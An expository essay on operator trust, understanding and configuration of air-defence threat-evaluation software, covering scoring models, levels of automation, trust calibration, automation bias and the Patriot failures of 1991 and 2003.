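# Operator trust in and understanding of threat-evaluation support systems, and what happens when cooperation fails

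## Threat evaluation and the people who operate its support systems

Threat evaluation is the part of air defence in which people judge whether a detected aircraft, missile or other object has the intent, capability and opportunity to do harm, and how urgent the threat is. Crews on warships and at ground-based batteries do this under severe time pressure, often for many objects at once. Many crews use a support system, which is software that identifies or ranks the objects, or recommends a response, while a human operator still takes part in the decision. The software usually outputs a threat value, which is a number or rank for how dangerous one object is to something the crew is defending, such as a bridge, an air base or the ship itself.

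The division of labour is older than the computer. Roux and van Vuuren (2008), in *Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment*, trace it to Britain's early radar defences, where women in the armed services moved icons around a large map as radar reports came in, and commanders used the map to decide where to send interceptors. Their earlier review, *Threat evaluation and weapon assignment decision support* (2007), reports that software combining threat evaluation with weapon assignment had become fairly common by the turn of the century. Most of it was on naval vessels, where the threat calculation covers only the ship. A ground-based unit has a harder job because it may have to protect several sites that are far apart and differ in importance.

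### Intent, capability and opportunity

Intent is the will to do harm, capability is the means to do it, and opportunity is being in a position to use those means now. A bomber crew on the far side of a border may have the intent and capability to attack but no opportunity.

Capability is easier to assess than intent, since it depends largely on the type of aircraft and what it carries. Operators and software can only infer a pilot's intent from signs such as heading, speed, altitude, emissions from a fire-control radar, or attempts to avoid detection. Roux and van Vuuren describe this judgement as often very subjective. They cite an explanation that it is hard to automate because the relevant evidence can be far apart in space and time, it can be of a kind that nobody thought to list beforehand, and nobody has a good model of how a human purpose turns into movements on a radar screen.

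Researchers also disagree on how to divide the concept. Helldin, Falkman and colleagues (2013), in *Transparency of Military Threat Evaluation through Visualizing Uncertainty and System Rationale*, use capability, intent and opportunity. Roux and van Vuuren's 2007 review uses only capability and intent, and puts distance from the defended asset under capability. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) treats opportunity as the result of combining the other two, and lists speed as a sign of both capability and intent. These choices affect the scores an operator sees. As an aircraft approaches, its capability score rises with proximity only if the system counts distance under capability. If speed counts toward both capability and intent, a fast aircraft scores higher on both. An operator who moves between two systems with the same labels could easily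 misread one of them.

### From radar echo to engagement order

An aircraft flying towards a defended air base can illustrate the chain that Roux and van Vuuren describe for a ground-based unit.

A search radar detects an aircraft. According to typical figures in Roux and van Vuuren's 2008 paper, a medium-range radar reports a new position every two to four seconds and is accurate to between 20 and 100 metres in range. Each sensor that detects the aircraft produces its own sensor track. Track-management software merges these into a single system track, which is the running record of the aircraft's position, speed, course and assigned identity. An unsuitable merging method can give the crew a worse picture than the worst single sensor would have.

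In the next step, identification, an operator called the air picture manager looks after the tracks and can change a track's hostility, its aircraft type or the number of aircraft in it. Part of the evidence comes from IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that friendly aircraft are equipped to answer. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises studies of experienced U.S. Navy air-defence personnel that identified 18 cues they use to rate an aircraft. The IFF signal was the second most important, after the aircraft's probable country of origin. In the example rules that Roux and van Vuuren give for a conventional war, either an incorrect reaction to an IFF challenge or the absence of any insignia is enough to class an aircraft as unknown or hostile. Neither proves hostility; a friendly pilot with a faulty transponder, for example, may also fail the challenge.

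Typically, only tracks classed as unknown or hostile go on to threat evaluation, so the crew may treat everything that arrives there as a threat and has permission to engage it. The software computes a threat value for the aircraft against each defended asset and places the aircraft in a ranked list. From that point the question is mostly how dangerous the aircraft is, and an error about whose aircraft it is can carry through to later steps.

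A second calculation uses the ranked list to suggest weapons. Truter (2016), in *Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework for Threat Evaluation*, describes the usual aim as minimising the combined chance that the threats survive, with each threat weighted by its threat value. Some software goes down the list and assigns each threat the best weapon for it, while other software optimises over all the threats at once. A wrong threat value can misdirect weapons in both cases, but a wrong order affects the first method more directly.

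The list and the suggestions then reach the fire control officer, the system's main user. South African doctrine requires this officer to send an engagement order manually before a proposed engagement goes ahead. The fire unit's crew replies that it will or cannot comply, and reports back on tracking, firing and the result. The fire control officer can usually also override the air picture manager's identification, and so is one of the last people who can catch a mistaken identity. To catch one, the officer has to doubt a track that several people and programs have already handled.

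### How the software arrives at a threat value

Published designs use rules, weighted scores, probabilistic models or classifiers, and many combine these. The designs differ a good deal in what an operator must know to understand the output.

Rules are the simplest way to evaluate threats. In Roux and van Vuuren's design, one set of rules flags an aircraft that enters a prohibited zone or uses electronic countermeasures. Another flags an aircraft whose speed departs from its own average by more than a preset number of standard deviations. These rules require little knowledge of the enemy, but a flag is either on or off, so two flagged aircraft appear equally threatening.

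Rules can also build up a graded rating. The algorithm that Liebhaber and Feher report starts from a baseline for the presumed type of aircraft and moves it up or down on a scale from 1 to 7 as data come in. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. They compared the algorithm's ratings with those of 17 experienced officers and found a correlation of 0.708, which was within the range of variation among the experts themselves. The algorithm also rated enemy tracks higher than friendly ones. This is decent agreement, but the correlation accounts for only about half of the variance (0.708 squared is 0.50), so an officer and the algorithm could still rank two aircraft differently. Agreement with experts is also a limited test, because an algorithm modelled on their judgement might repeat some of its faults. The same studies found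 that people tended to explain away data that conflicted with their first idea of what an aircraft was.

A weighted score turns each measurement into a number and adds them up. One of Roux and van Vuuren's scores compares an aircraft's course with the direction of the asset: an aircraft heading straight for the asset scores 1, one flying 60 degrees off that line scores 0.5, and one flying away scores 0. Another estimates the shortest time to the asset, on the pessimistic assumption that the aircraft turns as sharply as it can and then flies in at full speed. A fast jet that is close to an air base but flying away from it would therefore score 0 on course and high on time. Both calculations are sound, but they measure different things, and somebody has to decide how much each should count.

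Threat-evaluation systems often rely on the judgement of a panel of experts. Sahni and Das (2026), in *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process*, describe a recent example for air defence. They represent a target's attributes as fuzzy sets (which allow an aircraft to be "fast" to a degree), convert experts' subjective opinions into numbers with the analytic hierarchy process, and rank the targets by how closely each resembles an ideal case. Their simulated system runs without human intervention, but it still depends on the opinions the experts gave earlier.

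Probabilistic models replace the score with an estimate of how likely something is. The most demanding part of Roux and van Vuuren's design estimates the probability that an aircraft will destroy a given asset within a given time:

$$P(\text{kill}) \approx \sum_{C} P(\text{attack}) \cdot P(\text{hit} \mid \text{attack}) \cdot P(\text{kill} \mid \text{hit}) \cdot P(C \mid \text{kill, enemy})$$

Here $C$ runs over the combinations of aircraft, weapon and attack technique available to the enemy. The attack term includes the probability that the aircraft is an enemy, so doubt about identity lowers the threat value. The course score has no such factor. Judged by course and time alone, a friendly fighter returning to its own base with a broken transponder looks about as threatening as an aircraft can look. Only a model that includes doubt about identity, or an operator who thinks of it, would give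 it a lower threat value. But the probabilistic model needs detailed knowledge of enemy weapons and doctrine, which opponents do their best to keep secret.

Network models apply the same kind of reasoning to many linked variables. In *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, Johansson and Falkman (2008) used a Bayesian network, in which each variable depends on others through stated probabilities, so that their system could work with imperfect observations. In *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues estimate threat from evidence about intent and capability, and represent the uncertainty in the links between them. DST Group, an Australian defence research body, later tried their algorithm on naval warfare. It envisaged an aid whose ranking operators would consider alongside their own, a more modest role than supplying a finished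 list.

Classifiers sort tracks into categories. *Air Defense Threat Evaluation using Fuzzy Bayesian Classifier* (Mei, 2013) presents one for air defence. A learned classifier takes its sorting rule from past examples instead of an expert's list. Roux and van Vuuren suggest something similar for one component of their model, where data mining would estimate an attacker's weapon and technique. Learning from examples can find patterns that no expert would write down, but operators then have no short table of weights to consult and need some other explanation from the designers.

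It is hard to know which of these methods real systems use. Truter writes that many systems are in service around the world, but that companies are reluctant to publish how they work and most are in effect black boxes. Because of this secrecy, the open literature consists largely of academic designs and simulations. The manufacturer or the armed forces can still explain a system to its own operators.

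### What people configure

Configuration covers the parameters, weights, identification rules and degree of automation that people set before or during use. In Roux and van Vuuren's design, maintenance staff load many of these settings before deployment, and operators can still change some of them in action.

| Setting | What people choose | What it affects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defended assets | Which sites count, where they are, how much each matters | How far a threat to one site moves an aircraft up the list |
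| Identification rules | What makes a track unknown or hostile, and which classes go on to evaluation | Which aircraft are on the list at all |
| Models and weights | Which flags and scores run, their thresholds, how to combine them | The order of the list |
| Enemy data | Expected aircraft, weapons and attack profiles | The probability estimates |
| Degree of automation | Anything from manual to fully automatic | What happens if the operator does nothing |

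The calculation weights the threat to each defended asset by that asset's priority. An aircraft's overall threat value is $T_j = \sum_k V_k T_{jk}$, where $T_{jk}$ is the threat that aircraft $j$ poses to asset $k$ and $V_k$ is the priority of that asset, with the priorities adding up to 1. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an air base has priority 0.8 and a bridge 0.2. An aircraft that scores 0.9 against the bridge and 0.1 against the base gets 0.26 overall. Another that scores 0.4 against both gets 0.40 and ranks higher, although only the first scores high against either asset. The commander may want this ranking, but an operator who has forgotten about the priorities might think the software had broken.

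Roux and van Vuuren describe the degree of automation using five levels from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley. The operator may do everything by hand, choose among options the computer suggests, consent to an action it recommends, veto an action it will otherwise carry out, or have no part at all. The step from consent to veto is especially important because it changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. With the same threat value on the screen, the system holds fire under consent but fires under veto. Ships often run such systems fully automatically where missiles launched from a distance are the main danger, whereas the South African ground-based doctrine requires the officer's order.

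Roux and van Vuuren want operators to have a lot of freedom to configure the system, because people reason differently and one officer may reasonably switch off a probabilistic model for which another has good data. Their own review includes a counter-argument from Cohen and Tolcott, who say that a system with every conceivable option is more likely to overwhelm its users than to help them, and that designers should offer a small set of strategies that people in the field actually use. Flexibility also means that each operator needs to know more about the current state of the system. If one officer changes the weights and another takes over the console, the second is reading a list built on the first one's preferences.

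### An invented example

The weights given to intent and capability can determine which of two objects ranks as the greater threat. In a hypothetical example, the threat value is a weighted sum of intent and capability. Object A scores 0.9 on intent and 0.4 on capability, while object B scores 0.4 on intent and 0.9 on capability. Both have equal opportunity to do harm, so opportunity cannot affect their order.

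| Object | Intent | Capability | Weights 0.7 intent, 0.3 capability | Weights 0.3 intent, 0.7 capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

The same two objects can rank differently depending on how the software combines their scores. When intent has more weight, A leads by a comfortable margin. Swapping the weights puts the other object ahead by the same margin. With equal weights the two tie at 0.65, and if the software multiplied the scores, as a probabilistic model might, they would tie at 0.36.

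An operator who sees only "A 0.75, B 0.55" cannot tell why A ranks above B. A might be a lightly armed aircraft behaving aggressively and B a heavily armed one on a harmless-looking course. A radio warning might be enough to deal with A, while B might need close watching in case it turns. An operator who knows that the system gives more weight to intent than to capability can at least consider whether that suits the mission. The officers whom Liebhaber and Feher consulted also objected to bare numbers, because they thought these suggested a precision that a threat rating does not have.

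Operators arguably don't need to know the weights if somebody competent has tested them under the conditions in which the system is used, much as a driver can follow a navigation system without knowing how it trades distance against traffic. Relying on those tests is harder to justify when the enemy, the mission or the settings differ from those tested, as they tend to in wartime. Operators also need some way to notice the mismatch.

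### Trust, reliance and transparency

Trust is an operator's attitude that the system will help in an uncertain situation where a mistake could have serious consequences. Reliance is whether the operator then accepts the system's output, checks it or overrides it. Transparency is the extent to which the display shows the operator what the system concludes, why, and with what uncertainty.

Designers tend to treat trust as a requirement. Roux and van Vuuren say it is essential that operators have confidence in their support software, and propose using the level of that confidence to guide how much to automate. They cite no experiment for this. Their 2008 paper adds a commercial reason, which is that a system has to confirm what operators already think in order to sell. But software that always agrees with the operator wins confidence easily and adds little beyond speed and reassurance. The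 system's judgement is most useful when it differs from the operator's and is right, which is also when the operator most needs a reason to believe it.

In 2013, Helldin and colleagues found little research on making threat-evaluation systems transparent to operators, so they asked operators what they needed. *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, a thesis on the wider subject, notes that several incidents suggest automation increases the need for human involvement and expertise, even though it was often meant to reduce workload. If that holds for air defence, a crew that gets better software also needs to know more about it. The claim to test is therefore that operators must trust, configure and understand a threat-evaluation support system, or they and the system will cooperate badly and perform worse than the available information allows.

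## How trust, understanding and reliance should fit together

The research behind this claim comes mostly from civilian settings such as paper mills, cockpits, nuclear plants and a simulated pasteurisation plant. It applies to air defence because there, too, software does part of a job and a person decides how far to rely on it. But the research supports a different requirement from the one designers tend to state. Operators' trust should match how well the system works, which means they should trust a poor system very little.

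### Trust as an attitude, reliance as an act

The definition of trust as an attitude comes from Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on trust between people and trust in machines. Earlier researchers had defined trust as an expectation, a willingness to be vulnerable, or the act of relying. Lee and See put these in a sequence, in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention turns into behaviour if circumstances allow.

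The last step, from intention to reliance, often fails. An officer may trust a threat ranking and mean to use it, but run out of time or find that the system is misconfigured. Another officer may distrust the ranking and follow it anyway because they have no other information. So a count of how often operators accept a system's recommendations measures their reliance on it, but is a fairly poor measure of their trust.

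Reliance also depends on how good people think they are at the job. Operators with high self-confidence and low trust tend to work manually, and those with the opposite combination tend to hand over to the automation. Neither judgement is especially accurate. In one study that Lee and See cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed just as well.

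Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably. For a threat-evaluation system, that would include how often its rankings turned out right. Process is how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation, which would include how it weighs intent against capability. Purpose is what the designers built the system for, which would include whether they meant it for aircraft or ballistic missiles.

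A new operator has no record of the system's performance on which to base trust. But when experimenters gave operators a written description of what the automation was for, trust based on its purpose was high from the start. Trust that has only one basis tends to be fragile, and air-defence crews' trust may stay fragile for long periods because real attacks are rare.

### What calibration requires

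Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Trust that exceeds the capability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Lee and See add two properties, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the system's capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or moment, or to the whole system over the long run.

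An officer's trust can be calibrated on average and still be wrong for particular kinds of object. In an invented example, a system classifies fast, high-flying objects correctly 98% of the time and slow, low-flying ones 70% of the time, and a crew sees equal numbers of each. The system is right 84% of the time overall. An officer who expects that accuracy for both kinds trusts the system too little on the fast objects and too much on the slow ones.

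Lee and See also report that a fault affects trust most when it occurs, and that the effect then fades over time. In one analysis, an equation modelling this pattern accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance. A small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant error, and people will keep using faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance. This is sensible, because an officer who knows that a radar overstates range by 200 metres can correct for it.

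Operators who distrust a system don't use it, so they don't see it perform and their trust doesn't recover. This feedback loop should be weaker for a threat ranking than for automatic engagement, because an officer can compare a ranking with their own judgement without acting on it, but can observe automatic engagement only by letting the system act.

Lee and See's first recommendation to designers is to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". The same principle should qualify Roux and van Vuuren's demand that operators have confidence in their support software, because confidence is useful only to the extent that the software's performance justifies it.

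### Misuse, disuse and automation bias

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard names for the two errors. Misuse is overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor poorly or decide badly. Disuse is neglect of automation that could have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to step in after the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

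Parasuraman and Riley use a third term, abuse, for cases where designers and managers automate functions without regard to the effect on human performance. Operators are then left with whatever tasks the automation doesn't do. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse promotes both misuse and disuse, which makes designers and managers partly to blame for operators' mistakes.

Automation bias is one route to misuse, in which the operator accepts the machine's output instead of looking for evidence personally. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, distinguish errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, from errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. Their military example of commission is the U.S. Army's Patriot missile system, which they contrast with a case of harmful bias against automation involving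 the Navy's Aegis combat system. They trace automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. The bias can occur without advanced technology or time pressure, as in their example of the British Post Office, where a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters despite substantial evidence of system errors.

According to Parasuraman and Riley, disuse commonly results from false alarms, which often occur because designers set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the dangerous condition is.

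### One system, two conditions

The following numbers are invented. A system flags 95% of hostile objects and 2% of friendly ones. If $p$ is the share of all objects that are hostile, Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged object is hostile:

$$P(\text{hostile} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p + 0.02\,(1-p)}$$

The table applies this to 20,000 objects in each of two conditions.

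| Share of objects that are hostile | Hostile objects flagged | Friendly objects flagged | Flags that are right | Unflagged objects that are hostile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 2 | 9,500 of 10,000 | 200 of 10,000 | 98% | about 1 in 21 |
| 1 in 200 | 95 of 100 | 398 of 19,900 | 19% | about 1 in 3,900 |

The software, its settings and its error rates are the same in both rows. An officer who accepts a flag is almost always right in the first row but wrong about four times in five in the second. Friendly objects far outnumber hostile ones in the second row, so even the small fraction that trigger a flag produce more false flags than correct ones. A flag is as likely to be right as wrong when about 2% of objects are hostile.

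The absence of a flag, by contrast, becomes more reliable as hostile objects become rarer. When half the objects are hostile, about 1 in 21 unflagged objects is an enemy, which is too many for the officer to relax. When hostile objects are rare, the officer can nearly always trust the absence of a flag. No single level of trust in this system therefore suits all conditions, and the operator needs to know both error rates and roughly how common hostile objects currently are.

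A flag that is right 19% of the time is still useful, because it raises the probability that an object is hostile from 0.5% to 19%. That easily justifies a closer look and a radio call. Whether it justifies a missile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be and how long the crew can wait. Even ideal reliance leaves some errors. In the first condition, an officer who accepted every flag would engage 200 friendly objects along with the 9,500 hostile ones.

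Designers could try to fix the second condition by raising the threshold. With detection still at 95%, the system would have to flag no more than about 0.48% of friendly objects, instead of 2%, for half its flags to be right. But a higher threshold usually makes the system miss more enemies. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* describes the same trade-off for real hazard warnings, where rare events raise the false-alarm rate if designers also want few misses. Operators may then ignore the advice altogether, which is known as the cry-wolf effect.

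The example probably understates the difficulty for a real crew. How likely a flagged track is to be hostile depends on the share of hostile objects among the tracks that the identification rules let through. If a commander tightens or loosens those rules, that likelihood can change while the display looks the same. The error rates can also change, since an enemy may fly like an airliner to avoid being flagged.

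Operators' trust also takes time to adjust when the reliability of the flags changes. A crew that spends months in peacetime learning that most flags are false is right to distrust them. If war then breaks out overnight, the flags become reliable before the crew learns to trust them. A crew that trains on exercises full of enemy aircraft and then deploys near a busy civil air route will trust the flags too much, which may be more dangerous for airline passengers. In both cases the operators would need to reason from the change in conditions, because their experience is out of date. Experiments would need to test whether they can do so when given figures for the new conditions.

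### Why operators get the hardest cases

The theory so far assumes that the operator is attentive and competent to judge. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation tends to undermine both. A designer who regards people as unreliable automates everything possible and leaves the operator the tasks that nobody knows how to automate, including watching for failures and taking over when one occurs.

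Bainbridge argues that operators who may have to take over from an automated system lose their skills without practice. After months of monitoring, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one, yet has to step in just when something unusual is wrong. Operators also need time to understand the current situation. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. An air-defence officer who has to join an engagement when an alarm sounds has no such time to prepare.

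Watching is no easier. Bainbridge cites studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Keeping a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If designers installed the computer because it can consider more factors, and do so faster, than a person can, the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. It is unclear why human judgement should be adequate for judging the result if it was inadequate for the original task.

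Bainbridge argues that when people must monitor the details, the computer should use methods and a pace the operator can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. Lee and See similarly suggest that simpler, less capable automation may sometimes be the better choice. This is a reason to prefer rules and weighted scores to a learned classifier, but only if the operator's checks can make up for the lost accuracy.

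Mica Endsley, whose levels of automation Roux and van Vuuren use, calls the general problem the automation conundrum. According to *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), more autonomy and better reliability make operators less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed. In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley attributes this loss of awareness to weaker vigilance, changes in the information people receive, and the shift from active to passive processing.

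Experiments that Lee and See review give this some support. People with several tasks and highly reliable automation missed failures, while people whose only task was monitoring detected almost all of them. The multitask results were the same with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. In a related study, handing a monitoring task back to people for 10 minutes substantially improved their later detection of failures. Personality is a poor guide to who will miss failures. In one condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers.

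Researchers disagree about how far the pattern extends to experts doing complex work. A meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues found that a higher degree of automation helps in routine operation and hurts when the automation fails, a pattern known as the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning tested this with expert operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator and reported no such trade-off in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not properly tested the prediction. Air-defence crews are more like the nuclear operators than like students in a laboratory, so it seems best to treat the conundrum as a tendency that training and job design may offset. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated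 systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human variability is an indispensable asset and that few of the usual remedies would work without it. An air defence officer who departs from the expected response may be making a mistake, or may be the only person who has noticed one. A rule that makes such departures difficult reduces officers' mistakes, but also makes it harder for them to act on the mistakes they notice.

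### Partner or tool

In 1983, Bainbridge was already asking how people and computers might collaborate on decisions instead of dividing the tasks between them. Klein and colleagues (2004) explain such cooperation through predictability, the ability to direct one's partner, and common ground. Each partner should be able to anticipate what the other will do and change it as circumstances change. Both should work from shared knowledge and assumptions, and repair them when they diverge.

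An air-defence crew can test a support system against these conditions. The officer should be able to predict that an aircraft will drop down the list when it turns away, and by roughly how much. Common ground breaks down when the officer hears over the radio that a friendly patrol is returning late, because the software cannot take that into account until somebody enters it. The officer should also be able to direct the system by correcting an identity or changing an asset's priority, and see the ranking respond. Predictability was an early problem in aviation, where pilots were sometimes surprised by cockpit automation and unable to predict what it would do next (Casner, 2019, *What Do We Tell Drivers*).

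The obvious objection is that a machine is a tool, not a teammate. Lee and See provide much of the support for this objection, although they borrow heavily from research on trust between people. Automation has no intentions, only a purpose its designers gave it. Trust between people is also mutual, because each person knows something of how the other sees them, whereas a threat list cannot form a view of the officer.

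In an experiment that Lee and See describe, participants running a simulated pasteurisation plant could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. How participants thought others saw them affected their willingness to delegate to the supposed operator, but not to the machine. One explanation is that people see responsibility as shared with a human partner but as theirs alone with a machine.

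Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way to think about automation without treating it as a teammate. He treats levels of automation and human control as separate dimensions and recommends designs that are high on both. A threat-evaluation system might compute everything automatically and still let the officer inspect, correct and stop it.

The objection seems right about what machines are, but most of the practical advice still applies, because a good tool should also be predictable and easy to direct. The comparison with a teammate is misleading about common ground. A human colleague may notice that the officer has misunderstood something and speak up. Ordinary threat-evaluation software can't detect a misunderstanding unless its designers have built in a check for that specific one, so people must do nearly all the work of detecting mismatches.

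### How cooperation fails

A bad outcome is not a failure of cooperation if nobody could have known better from the information available. Failures of cooperation can start in different places. The cases in this table are again invented.

| Failure | Example | What might have prevented it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong acceptance | An officer engages an airliner that the system has labelled hostile, although its altitude and route suggest otherwise | A check against evidence already on hand |
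| Wrong rejection | After a week of false alarms, an officer dismisses a correct one | Knowing that conditions had changed |
| Unsuitable configuration | Wartime identification rules remain in force over a civil air route | Knowing the current settings and what they assume |
| Misread display | An officer reads one aircraft's altitude as another's | A clearer layout, or a colleague reading it back |
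| Unnoticed bad input | Software merges two aircraft into one track, with the wrong identity | A second sensor, or a warning that the data conflict |

Better-calibrated trust would mainly help with the first two. An officer could trust the software exactly the right amount and still read the wrong line of the display. One failure can also lead to another. A bad merge of sensor data may end with an officer accepting a false identity, and an investigator who looks only at the last step will conclude that the officer trusted the machine too much. Retraining the officer would leave the merging fault in place for the next crew.

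Wrong acceptance and wrong rejection have several causes. Those that *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) identifies include failing to recognise that both an automated and a manual option exist, and misjudging how useful each one is. Information about reliability addresses the second cause, but it doesn't help an officer who hasn't realised that the system is in automatic mode.

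### Where understanding is not enough

How well operators rely on a system depends partly on what they understand about it. In Lee and See's account, trust guides reliance when a complete understanding is impractical, and the useful knowledge is how the context affects the system's capability. In the Bayes example, an officer who knew the error rates and the share of hostile objects could act sensibly without knowing the algorithm. An officer who knew the whole algorithm but assumed wartime conditions in peacetime would misread most flags.

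Even when an officer understands that a track could be wrong, that understanding may be of no use without independent information to compare the track with. Take the flag that is right 19% of the time. If a second, fully independent check with the same error rates also indicates a hostile object, the probability that the object is hostile rises to about 92%. But if the second display only repeats the track that produced the first flag, the probability stays at 19%, and more displays of the same track don't change it.

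Time is the next constraint. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025) report in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* that drivers often need about 27 seconds to recover from a secondary task before they take over an automated car. The figure may not transfer to a trained crew at a console, but an aircraft flying at 500 knots covers almost 7 kilometres in that time. Bainbridge held that failures which develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build the process if engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Some researchers whom Lee and See cite would also give automation the final authority in time-critical situations. Human understanding would still be necessary, but it would have to come from the people who choose the identification rules and engagement settings hours or weeks earlier, with less knowledge of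 the particular aircraft.

The operator also needs the power to act. Saghafian and colleagues say an overseer must know enough about how the system operates and be able to intervene. They treat transparency as a step towards oversight that cannot replace the ability to intervene. A fire control officer usually has that ability, but an air picture manager who spots an error and must first persuade a superior may use up the seconds available to correct it.

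## Patriot failures in 1991 and 2003

The U.S. Army's Patriot missile system failed with fatal results in both American-led wars against Iraq. In 1991 a battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at a missile it should have engaged. In 2003 Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. The 1991 failure came from a limit that nobody had explained to crews in terms they could use, while the two shootdowns involved trust, configuration and poor information to different degrees.

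A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station and a set of launchers, and a battalion headquarters coordinates about six batteries. The system has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator consents, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the operator vetoes (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and wrote much of the public analysis of the 2003 losses.

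### A clock error at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud ballistic missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, killing 28 soldiers and wounding 97 people, the latter figure according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. No Patriot battery fired at the missile. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the U.S. government for Congress, examined the software and the Army's analyses. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) attributes the failure to a timing error that made the radar look in the wrong place.

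When the radar detects something that resembles a Scud, the computer predicts where the object will be a moment later. The radar then processes only that part of the sky, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. The system filters out anything outside the gate.

The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time of the last detection. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the computer had to convert the count into a decimal number of seconds. A tenth has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The conversion therefore lost about a millionth of a second for every second that the system had been running. The resulting shift in the range gate is roughly

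$$\text{shift} \approx v \times 9.5 \times 10^{-7} \times t$$

where $v$ is the target's speed and $t$ is the time since the last restart. GAO's figures, which imply a target speed of about 2,000 metres per second, show how the error grew.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
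| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Army office responsible for Patriot's software told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which took about 20 hours. The battery protecting Dhahran's air base had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times that far.

Engineers designed Patriot for a war in which the error would have mattered much less. They expected it to face Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, flying at up to about twice the speed of sound, and to move after a few hours in one place. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in fixed positions and faced missiles flying at about five times the speed of sound. The shift grows with both target speed and running time, so both changes made it larger.

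The Army had two weeks' warning. On 11 February, the software office received Israeli data that showed a 20% shift after 8 hours. Its officials thought this was unusual because they assumed other users didn't run the system for that long. They still wrote a correction and released it on 16 February, but they didn't use the data to calculate when the system would stop being effective. The calculation is simple, since 20% in 8 hours is 2.5% an hour, which reaches 50% after 20 hours.

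On 21 February, the office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and told them that new software was on its way. It did not say how many hours were too long, because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose targets. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset its clock. A crew told to restart every 8 hours could have kept the error small without understanding registers or binary fractions. Six batteries protected the airfields and ports around Dhahran, so they could presumably have taken turns restarting. The message's phrase "very long" was much less useful than an 8-hour limit, since a crew that had run its equipment for four days without visible trouble might reasonably think it meant weeks. GAO does not establish whether the crew at the air base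 read the message, so a better one might also have failed to reach them.

A more sceptical crew would probably have done no better during the attack. The system never tracked the Scud, so it gave the operators no threat value or recommendation to doubt. They needed to know about the limit beforehand. American commanders had also made the fault harder to find by refusing to attach external data recorders, because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders used recorders, and the data revealed the problem.

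### Confidence after the Gulf War

Patriot came out of the 1991 war with an excellent reputation, but its success rate is disputed. MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005) recounts that President George H. W. Bush credited it with shooting down 41 of 42 Scuds, whereas a congressional investigation in 1992 concluded that it had hit no more than 4 of 47. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) reviews the long argument that followed between the Army and its critics. Soldiers who trusted Patriot because of its performance in 1991 were therefore relying partly on a success rate that might have been badly wrong.

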